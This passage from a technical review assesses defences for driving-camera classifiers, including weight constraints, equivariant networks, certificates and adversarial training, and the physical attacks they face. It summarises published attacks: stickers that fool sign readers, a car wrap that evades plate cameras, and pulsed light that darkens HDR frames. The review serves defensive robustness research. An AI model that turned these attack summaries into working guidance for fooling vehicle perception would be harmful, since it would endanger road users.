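Full square symmetry removes about three-quarters of the filter weights and lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 points. Restricting only the first layer lowers accuracy by at most 0.8 points, whichever rule is used. For several combinations, a statistical test showed no significant difference from the unconstrained network, but with only five runs the test could easily miss a small loss.

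Hu, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2018), in *Exploring Weight Symmetry in Deep Neural Networks*, mainly tied weights between channels. For example, the filter that carries signals from channel 5 to channel 9 equals the one from channel 9 to channel 5. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels then needs 2,080 different filters instead of 4,096. The table shows the effect on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters, without and with symmetry | Clean accuracy, without and with symmetry |
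|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.2 million / 3.0 million | 71.8% / 69.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.8 million / 8.6 million | 69.5% / 68.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million / 20.0 million | 76.5% / 76.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.7 million / 34.0 million | 77.9% / 77.6% |

The loss is largest for MobileNet, a compact network designed for mobile devices. Such networks are also attractive for car computers. Symmetry within each filter gave a worse trade-off than symmetry between channels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a small network's accuracy by 1.2 points and removed 15% of its parameters, while symmetry between channels lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and removed 21%.

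Neither team tested adversarial inputs, so these experiments show only that networks can often be made symmetric without losing much accuracy. Symmetry between channels does not limit how much a layer amplifies small changes to its input, because doubling every weight doubles the amplification and leaves the layer symmetric.

### Rotated copies of a filter

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended weight sharing from shifts to other transformations, such as rotations. In the simplest rotation-equivariant layer, the computer learns one filter and applies it in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Rotating the vertical-edge filter this way gives four detectors, for edges with the pale side on the right, top, left or bottom. All four use the same nine weights per colour.

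Rotating the image by a quarter-turn rotates each feature map and reorders the four maps. The map that responded to pale right-hand sides now matches the one for pale tops or bottoms, depending on the direction of the turn. Unlike full square symmetry, this sharing lets each filter detect edges.

### The 2025 test of equivariant networks

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested whether equivariant layers help networks resist pixel attacks without adversarial training. They added these layers in several ways to ordinary networks with 4 or 10 convolutional layers.

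- In the parallel design, ordinary filters and rotated filters both process the picture, and the network stacks their feature maps.
- A larger parallel version adds a third branch, which applies shared filters to the picture at several sizes.
- The weighted version has the same three branches but adds their maps together in learned proportions.
- In the cascaded design, ordinary and equivariant layers follow one another.

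The three-branch parallel network generally resisted FGSM and PGD best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at both depths. Wang and colleagues also used PGD to test the branches separately on CIFAR-100.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49% | Below 1% |
| With scale branch | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| With rotation branch | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| With both branches | 29.62% | 6.04% |

The other two designs, the cascaded and weighted networks, did poorly. With 10 layers, their accuracy fell below 15% under FGSM and to almost zero under PGD at larger budgets. Both also contain rotation-equivariant layers, so adding symmetry is not enough to make a network robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cascaded layers discard useful variety in the features and that the weighted network relies too heavily on its learned proportions.

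The parallel networks are not equivariant as a whole because their ordinary branch breaks the symmetry, so Wang and colleagues also built networks in which every convolutional layer is rotation-equivariant. The table compares the 10-layer version on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network trained adversarially. The second column assumes pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| ε | Steps out of 255 | Equivariant, FGSM | Equivariant, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
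|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 73.01% | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 67.09% | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 60.23% | 37.80% | 42.1% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 44.93% | 12.46% | – |

The 64.96% is for a budget about a third of the usual 8/255. That standard budget is 0.031 on this scale, so the result at 0.03 is the closest to a standard test. Under PGD, adversarial training did better than the equivariant network at every budget with results for both, and its lead grew from 2 points at 0.01 to 4 points at 0.05. Under FGSM, the equivariant network was ahead at 0.03 and 0.05. On CIFAR-100, the equivariant network's accuracy was only 4.08% under PGD at 0.10.

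### Why the result needs a stronger attack

An accuracy of 52% at almost 8/255 would be extraordinary for a network without adversarial training, since the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached only 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

The appendices report no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, and they do not give the number of PGD steps. PGD did more damage than FGSM, as expected, but that does not rule out gradient masking. The tables for the fully equivariant networks also omit clean accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much the symmetry reduces it.

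The scale of the pixel values could also matter. Many programs first divide them by their typical spread, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack used these rescaled values, an ε of 0.03 would allow a change of only about 2 brightness steps. This is speculation, but it should be easy to check in the published code. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would be more informative.

### Corrupted pictures

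Wang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur. The table gives average accuracy on images that are both corrupted and attacked.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
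| Weighted | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Cascaded | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At the smallest budget, the rotation branch nearly doubles accuracy, but only to 14%, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. At a budget of 0.04, its advantage over the ordinary network is 0.08 percentage points, or 8 pictures in 10,000.

The network with both branches, the best on uncorrupted pictures, does worse than the ordinary network at every budget. A defence that fails on foggy or blurred pictures would be a poor choice for a car. Even the rotation-only network was only 6.97% accurate in fog at the smallest budget, compared with 3.64% for the ordinary network.

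### Equal sensitivity is not low sensitivity

To explain their results, Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an equivariant network is equally sensitive to changes in a picture and in its rotated copies. They conclude that the network should have better robustness guarantees. They calculate these guarantees with CLEVER, which gives only an estimate.

The proof does not show that the sensitivity is small. The earlier one-layer classifier whose weights are all 0.01 gives a picture the same score in any orientation, and even with its pixels shuffled. Its sensitivity is the same everywhere, but an attacker can shift its score as far as that of any other one-layer classifier with weights of that size.

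Equivariance also extends a network's mistakes to transformed images. Cohen and Welling point out that if an equivariant network gives two images the same output, it also gives their transformed versions the same output. For example, if a network equivariant to quarter-turns gives an altered stop sign the same output as a merge sign, it will still do so when both images are rotated by a quarter-turn.

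A second theorem concerns small steps along the path that a picture follows as it rotates. The tested networks have only quarter-turn symmetry, which gives four separate pictures instead of a path. Even with smooth rotation, the path would cover only one of the 3,072 directions in which a small colour picture can change. Pixel attacks mostly use the other directions, where, according to the proof, the change in the gradient is "not bounded by symmetry".

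Symmetry could still help indirectly. Averaging a network's scores over four rotations may make it less sensitive to faint patterns, and sharing weights may steer training towards more dependable shapes. But averaging can also shrink the margin, so checking for a net gain requires a reliable attack.

### Earlier experiments

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) had already compared ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks. On CIFAR-10, both networks had 44 layers and 2.6 million parameters. The attacks rotated pictures by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 3 pixels or bent them locally. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on pictures the network had classified correctly before the attack.

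| Attack | Ordinary | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| Shift | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Local bending | 83.4% | 83.1% |

Symmetry protected against rotation and shifts, and clean accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.9%. But the benefit depended on the design. On MNIST, 20.5% of the combined attacks fooled a network with filters built for rotation by any angle, compared with 6.2% for an ordinary network.

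Dumont and colleagues also tried FGSM and DeepFool, which fooled the classifiers almost completely in nearly every case. They found no significant gain in robustness to pixel attacks. This conflicts with the FGSM results of Wang and colleagues, though differences in budget and network design may explain part of the gap.

Symmetry may even make pixel attacks easier. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrate this with two grey pictures (pixel value 0), one with a white dot (1) and the other with a black dot (−1). An ordinary linear classifier can rely on the dot's pixel alone, so an attacker needs an l2 change of 1 to reach the decision boundary.

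Singla and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears, the best one gives every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness. In a picture with 1,024 pixels, an attacker can cancel the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024. The l2 size of this change is 1/√1,024, or about 0.03.

They found the same pattern in trained networks. On MNIST, they changed the padding around the picture to vary how strongly one network design ignored shifts. The share of pictures that kept their label after a random shift ranged from about 15% to 98%, and the more shift-invariant networks were less robust under PGD. This is better evidence than their comparisons of well-known ImageNet networks, which differ in many other ways. However, the attack used only 10 steps.

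Sharing weights can make a network easier or harder to fool, depending on the data. On artificial data made of random patterns, fooling a shift-invariant network, which shares weights, took an average change of 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a network without shared weights. On data made of regular waves, fooling the shift-invariant network took a larger change than fooling the other network, 0.272 compared with 0.129. Shifting a wave produces a mixture of waves already in its class, while shifting a random pattern produces a new pattern that the network must also classify correctly. Sharing therefore seems to help when shift symmetry fits the data and to hurt when it forces the network to ignore differences that help separate the classes.

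In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues prove that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to rotations and shifts trades off against robustness to pixel changes. According to Singla and colleagues, earlier experiments by Kamath's team found that training ordinary and equivariant networks on more strongly rotated pictures made them less robust to pixel attacks.

### Does rotation symmetry suit road signs?

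Rotation can change what a sign means. The German "keep right" sign shows a white arrow pointing diagonally down to the right on a blue disc. A quarter-turn clockwise makes the arrow point down to the left, which means "keep left". Both signs are classes in GTSRB, and a classifier that ignored either quarter-turns or mirror reflections could not tell them apart.

An equivariant network can preserve information about orientation. Its feature maps rotate with the image, so later layers with unrestricted weights can still distinguish the two arrows. The network can lose this distinction if its last stage averages over all orientations.

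Wang and colleagues' theory does not fit these signs well. Their proof assumes that a rotation leaves each class's score unchanged or negates it, but for the arrow signs, a quarter-turn should swap the scores of "keep left" and "keep right".

Quarter-turns are also the wrong symmetry for most driving. A sign may be tilted by a few degrees, for example on a bent pole, but it rarely lies on its side. Equivariance to quarter-turns doesn't guarantee anything about a 5-degree tilt. *R2Det* (2024), an object detection design, lets training adjust how far the filter copies deviate from exact rotations. This suits objects that are only roughly symmetric, but it weakens any guarantee based on exact symmetry.

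A sign classifier receives a picture already cropped around the sign, so it needs to tolerate only small shifts. Singla and colleagues suggest removing invariances that a task does not need. For signs, a designer could reduce shift invariance by using shared filters in the early layers and position-dependent weights in the later ones, as in the small sign network.

One defence instead exploits a network's lack of symmetry. Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, mirrors each picture before classifying it. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 73.24% when the attacker did not know about the mirroring. Mirroring would have no effect on a network with perfect mirror symmetry. Lindqvist mentions road-sign classifiers as a target of such attacks, but mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right", and a mirrored "30"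 is not a valid sign.

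## Do the gains carry over from pixel noise to stickers, light and shadow?

There is little evidence that the gains carry over. Certificates from capped networks cover changes far smaller than a sticker or a shadow. Only one published experiment seems to have tested a penalty on a network's weights against stickers on driving images. The penalised networks resisted stickers better than an ordinary one, but pixel noise still fooled them every time. Cars also combine many frames before they act, so a gain measured on single images may be larger or smaller on the road.

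### What an l2 certificate covers

Take a 32 × 32 colour picture, with its 3,072 values, and a network with a certified l2 radius of 36/255 on it. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount a, the l2 size of the change is a × √3,072, or about 55.4a. This stays within the radius only while a is below 0.65/255. In general,

guaranteed l∞ change = l2 radius ÷ √(number of values)

The smallest brightness change an 8-bit file can store is one step, and this certificate does not cover brightening the whole picture by even that much. Conversely, an l∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could concentrate the whole l2 change on one value.

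Suppose a sticker covers 5% of the picture and changes each of the 154 values beneath it by 0.5, half the brightness range. Its l2 size is √(154 × 0.5²), or about 6.2. That is 26 times the certified radius of 0.24 for the capped network in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. Changing even one value by 0.5 would exceed that radius. A shadow that darkens half the values from 0.8 to 0.4 has an l2 size of about 15.7, more than 100 times the usual test radius.

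Larger pictures widen the gap. A sharper camera records the same sticker with more pixels, and each of them changes as much as before.

| Picture | Values | l∞ change guaranteed by an l2 radius of 36/255 | l2 size of a sticker on 5% of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.65/255 | 6.2 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.32/255 | 12.4 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.09/255 | 43.4 |

Pictures of different signs also get further apart in l2 distance at higher resolution, so certified radii could in principle grow too, but in practice they have not grown as much. On ImageNet, the best capped network certified only 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.

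A change outside the certified radius will not necessarily fool the classifier. Ordinary graffiti often leaves the predicted label unchanged, and a capped network might also resist many deliberate stickers. Only testing the network against sticker attacks would show whether it does, because the certificate does not cover changes outside the radius.

### Noise and stickers exploit different weights

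The one-layer classifier shows why a gain against noise may not carry over. An l∞ attack shifts its score by ε times the sum of all the absolute weights. A sticker acts only on the weights beneath it:

largest shift = size of the change × sum of the absolute weights under the sticker

The attacker will therefore look for a place where the weights are large. The table compares two invented classifiers whose absolute weights have the same sum. The sticker again covers 154 values and changes each by 0.5.

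| Classifier | Shift from noise at 8/255 | Largest shift from the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 307 weights of size 0.1, the rest zero | 0.96 | 7.7 |

Both classifiers are equally sensitive to noise, but the sticker can shift the sparse one ten times as far. This is the worst case because it requires the large weights to be close enough together for one sticker to cover half of them. Galloway and colleagues saw a similar contrast in practice, when their digit classifier trained on FGSM inputs withstood noise but failed against large changes to a few pixels.

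Limiting the largest weights should help protect a linear classifier against stickers, but pruning and penalties on the sum of the weights may not. Deeper networks may behave differently.

### What attackers have achieved with stickers

In the classic experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed patterns that kept working as the camera's distance and angle changed, and confined them to the surface of the sign. Black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier trained on LISA, a collection of American signs, give the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against a classifier trained on GTSRB, stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames. The drive-by tests began 76 metres from the sign, at speeds of up to 32 km/h,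 according to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors.

These attacks were white-box, and the classifiers were small networks that the researchers had trained themselves. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked a real car's sign reader without access to its software. They altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers and counted on some also fooling the car. They at first expected fewer than 5% to do so, but report that such signs consistently fooled the car in drive-by tests.

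A broader test suggests that such success is uncommon. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team tried two versions of each of three published attacks on every pair and drove each combination three times.

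Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked. Both involved stop signs and the same car, and they succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks. An attack with a reported rate of 89.8% never worked, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes. Even for an attacker, then, results on one network are a poor guide to results on another.

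Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car from five brands, although they tested one model from each of four. They also drove at 5 mph in bright sunshine. They did not attack the cars' own software directly, and an attacker who extracted a car's network could probably do better.

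Other attacks make a detector report something that is absent. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes patches on a bare wall, 3 metres from the camera, that made a detector report a stop sign in 25% to 79% of cases. A pattern can also hide a whole vehicle. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside plate-reading camera made by Flock. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the car but its software did not classify it as a car. This was a single test, and Carscoops and TechSpot rely on Swearingen's account of it. A roadside camera also does a different job from a camera in a car, so the result is weak evidence about driving systems.

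### Light, shadow and the camera itself

Light can alter a sign's appearance without leaving a trace. Gupta and Passerone describe a test in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Other researchers have cast shadows on signs, or used patches that are inconspicuous by day but reflect a car's headlights at night. Because many cameras record an image row by row, another attack uses flickering diodes to add stripes to the picture that are invisible to people.

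Unlike noise, a shadow changes many pixel values in a regular way. If it halves the brightness of a patch with pixel values of 50 on the left and 200 on the right, the edge filter from the first section outputs 225 instead of 450. A cap on amplification limits how much later layers can enlarge that difference, but it does not train the network to classify the shadowed and unshadowed pictures as the same sign.

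Some attacks destroy image information before it reaches the network. Many cameras take several exposures of a scene in quick succession and merge them to preserve detail in both bright and dark areas. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, assumes that the light stays steady between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with pulsed light that brightens some exposures more than others. The merged picture can then come out too dark, too bright or with little contrast.

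The effect varied widely between cameras. Compared with steady light, the pulses made 50.0% of an iPhone's frames and 33.7% of a home security camera's frames extremely dark. Two small computer cameras and a compact camera mostly produced brighter pictures. Pulsed light also darkened many frames from a camera that was not using HDR, although few became extremely dark. HDR's merging of exposures may therefore not explain the whole effect.

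Domeke and colleagues ran a test in a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The light stood 3 metres in front of the camera. The table shows how often the area around each object lost at least half its brightness.

| Object | Typical change in brightness | Frames with severe darkening |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | +234% | 23.0% |
| Speed-limit sign | +102% | 0% |
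| Pedestrian | +305% | 0% |

In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. The sign and the pedestrian became brighter, but glare and flare obscured parts of the scene. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under the pulsed light it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal state, so they do not attribute the missing path to any particular component.

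The attack requires a direct line of sight. In simulation it weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it changed the picture's brightness by less than 8% even at the closest settings. Where the attack does work, though, no constraint on the weights can recover a cone that is missing from the picture.

### The one direct test on driving images

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) tested a soft weight constraint against stickers. Their ordinary classifier had three convolutional layers and one dense layer, and they trained it on the 18 most common sign types in LISA. They found that stickers caused sharp spikes in its feature maps after the first layer. An extra layer of blurring filters should flatten such spikes. For example, a filter that averages 7 × 7 positions reduces an isolated spike of 49 to 1.

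Instead of fixing the blur in advance, they let training choose the weights of the extra filters and added a penalty to the loss:

J + α · (sum over the extra filters of the largest absolute weight in each)

Here J is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. Making all of a filter's weights equal reduces its largest weight the most while keeping its overall effect, and a filter with equal weights computes an average. The penalty therefore acts on the large weights that a sticker exploits in the one-layer case.

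Raju and Lipasti ran the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues on 40 photographs of stop signs, giving the attacker full knowledge of the network. They tried each of the 17 wrong labels as a target. The table shows the share of photographs on which the attack fooled the network for its most successful target. For the adapted attacks, they restricted the sticker to smooth patterns that blurring would not remove, or added the defence's penalty to the attacker's loss.

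| Network | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91% | 90% | – |
| Extra 3 × 3 filters, weight penalty | 86.3% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Extra 5 × 5 filters, weight penalty | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Extra 7 × 7 filters, weight penalty | 87% | 30% | 35% |
| Penalty on uneven feature maps | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Adversarial training with pixel noise | 77.9% | 20% | – |

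The widest filters cut the attack's success from 90% to 35% but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. With 5 × 5 filters, most of the apparent gain disappeared under the adapted attack. The best result came from penalising differences between neighbouring signals in the feature maps. This penalty restricts the weights only indirectly, by making the first layer learn filters that produce smoother maps.

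The 7 × 7 result is limited evidence for several reasons. Raju and Lipasti did not report a network with the extra filters but no penalty, so the added layer may account for some or all of the gain. They also used different penalty strengths for different filter sizes. The test used only 40 photographs, all of stop signs, and each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The attack altered image files, so the new stickers were not tested in print or on the road. The first adapted attack fooled the 7 × 7 network on only 20% of the photographs, but changing one setting raised this to 35%, and a more thorough search might raise it further.

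The gain against stickers did not extend to pixel noise. In Raju and Lipasti's tests, a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255 fooled every version that had a weight or feature-map penalty, and did so on all the photographs. Blurring works on a sticker because the disturbance is local, whereas noise can reach every position at once.

It is less clear whether robustness to noise helps against stickers. It did in this experiment, where adversarial training with pixel noise reduced the attack's success from 90% to 20% but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. However, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that randomised smoothing and adversarial training with PGD had only limited effectiveness against three well-known physical attacks. Neither result concerns weight constraints, but they make it risky to assume that a gain carries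 over in either direction.

No published study appears to have tested a Lipschitz-capped, spectrally normalised or pruned network against stickers or patches on driving images. The KITTI and Cityscapes experiments with capped networks limited the l2 norm of the perturbations, and the verification benchmark for binary sign networks limited the l∞ norm.

### Quantised networks and patches on general photographs

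There is more evidence for quantised networks, though not from driving images. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, created patches that fooled full-precision networks, then applied them to versions that used fewer bits for weights and signals. On CIFAR-10, the patch was 6 × 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the picture. The table shows how often it succeeded.

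| Network and images | 32 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 98.1% | 64.9% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 99.9% | 66.4% | 61.1% | 55.4% |

On CIFAR-10, even 2-bit networks were only 10 to 13 points harder to fool. Moving the patch by 18 pixels in each direction lowered its success against a 2-bit ResNet-56 only from 73.1% to 70.1%, and rotating it by 30 degrees lowered it only to 70.4%. Guesmi and colleagues found that patches produced strong local signals in the feature maps at every precision, which would explain why coarse rounding did not remove them.

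The drop on ImageNet is probably not a sign of real robustness, although it looks more promising. These are transfer attacks, meaning the attacker built each patch on the 32-bit network and never adjusted it to the quantised one. Most of the drop for ResNet-34 occurs between 32 and 5 bits, and going from 5 bits to 2 adds only 13 points. This suggests that the patch lost much of its effect because the quantised network had different weights after retraining. A patch built directly on the 2-bit network would be a fairer test and would probably succeed more often.

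A follow-up, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), tested Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 and again found that quantisation alone did little to stop patch attacks. So far, the results for patches agree with those for pixel noise.

### How one wrong frame becomes a driving error

A car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches. Many systems track an object from frame to frame and keep it in memory for up to about three seconds. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars kept a sign and its position in memory much longer, until the car had passed it. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

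This memory makes it harder for an attack to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. An attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might otherwise recognise a stop sign to hide it, but only once to create a false sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack succeeds independently at each with probability p, it hides a sign with probability p¹⁰ and creates one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

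| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0% | 40% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A sticker that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so real frames are not independent. In the extreme case, an attack succeeds at all ten moments or at none, and both kinds of attack succeed with probability p. The true figures should lie between this case and the independent case. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account for published attacks on signs, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

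The same arithmetic applies to a gain from a weight constraint. If a constraint lowered the success of a hiding attack from 90% to 80% at each moment, the attack's chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach would fall from 35% to 11%, so a small gain on single pictures could be valuable. The same reduction would achieve almost nothing against a false sign. Robust accuracy alone does not distinguish these situations.

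Memory does not always protect the car. Both successful attacks fooled the car with the longer memory, so it must never have recognised the altered stop sign during the approach. A car also has less time to recognise a sign at ordinary road speeds than at the 5 mph of the tests.

The moment of recognition matters as well as the number of correct frames. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a paper by researchers at NIST, judge perception by whether a car recognises a stop sign in time to stop comfortably:

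stopping distance in metres = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 second, the stopping distance is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (friction 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (friction 0.25). If a sticker delays recognition until the car is 40 metres away, the car can still stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. Each extra second of delay uses up another 13.4 metres.

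By this standard, an attack that works only at long range may be harmless, while a brief one just before the stopping point could be dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues tested several detectors, mostly in simulation, and found that fog and low sun impaired them most. Recognition also worsened when the sign was farther away or partly covered. A constraint that improves robustness in clear, cropped pictures might therefore help less in the conditions where stopping distances are longest.

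### Tests of driving software

Errors in distance can matter as much as errors in labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on the network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The researchers edited the area around that car in each frame of recorded driving videos. The table shows the average error in metres.

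| Distance to the car ahead | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 |
| 20 to 40 m | 0.01 | 4.25 | 8.43 |
| 40 to 60 m | 0.03 | 3.92 | 8.11 |
| 60 to 80 m | 0.14 | 4.65 | 8.49 |

The error was largest at close range, where the car ahead fills more of the picture and the attacker can change more pixels. That car was less than 20 metres away, so an error of 34 metres means the network placed it much too far away. A following car that acted on this estimate might brake too late. But Chen and colleagues used recordings, so the software's response could not change the images that followed. They also altered the image data directly, which is harder than putting a sticker on a bumper.

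The stop-sign test is less informative. A detector scored 95.1% under Auto-PGD, 72.7% under FGSM and 70.5% under random noise. Auto-PGD is a strong attack and should do more damage than random noise, so it was almost certainly not working properly here, and the 95.1% should not count as evidence of robustness.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks that could affect the movement of small robot cars, which followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second using a single camera. False lane lines from a projector strongly changed the steering without slowing the computer. PGD also disturbed the steering, but the team computed it on the car, which delayed the control software, so part of its effect could have come from the delay rather than the altered images.

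These robot cars had no second sensor to check the camera against. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on a full driving system in which an attack made the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without affecting the car's behaviour. Radar or lidar could also detect a pedestrian or a cone that the camera misses. But Domeke and colleagues warn that a car may keep relying on a damaged camera image if nothing marks it as faulty.

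## How do weight constraints compare and combine with other defences?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has made classifiers harder to fool than any weight constraint used alone. Unlike adversarial training, a strict cap on how much the network amplifies changes to its input guarantees some robustness. Adding a constraint to adversarial training may raise robust accuracy by a few percentage points, but the tests so far used easy images or unreliable attacks. Two defences for driving, published in August 2026, get most of their gains from something other than weight constraints.

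### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the average loss low on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging change δ for each picture, and the outer minimum represents the designer, who picks the weights θ. In practice, the computer runs several steps of PGD on each picture in a batch, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It repeats this with the next batch and the new weights.

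PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the worst change to a stop sign would raise the loss to 2.0 and PGD finds one that raises it to 1.6, training uses the 1.6. As Brau and colleagues point out, training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a stronger attack may find a worse change that PGD missed.

Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so using ten steps per batch multiplies the computing needed for training by roughly 11. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

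In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and later networks may have done better. Bartoldson's group used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. GTSRB is smaller than CIFAR-10, so a traffic-sign classifier would probably need generated images too.

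Tests on driving images show how much the choice of training attack matters. Chen and colleagues retrained OpenPilot's distance network on 9,600 altered video frames. Training on a mixture of four attacks cut the network's average error under the Auto-PGD attack from 34.45 to 5.84 metres for cars less than 20 metres ahead. But when they added random noise to the images, the retrained network placed cars 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close on average, which might make a car brake unnecessarily. The original network's average error with the same noise and distance range was 0.14 metres.

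Chen and colleagues also retrained a stop-sign detector. Training it on sticker attacks lowered its score under FGSM from 72.7% to 40.8%, so adversarial training against one kind of attack can make another more effective. They appear to have tested the retrained networks on pictures altered to fool the original networks, so attacks designed for the retrained networks could lower their scores further.

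### Randomised smoothing and its cost

Randomised smoothing does not constrain the weights. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so a small change to the picture can shift the vote only a little. This gives a certificate:

certified l2 radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

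Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and the radius is about 0.5.

The software can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. For σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the table shows the best case, in which every copy in the sample gets the same label.

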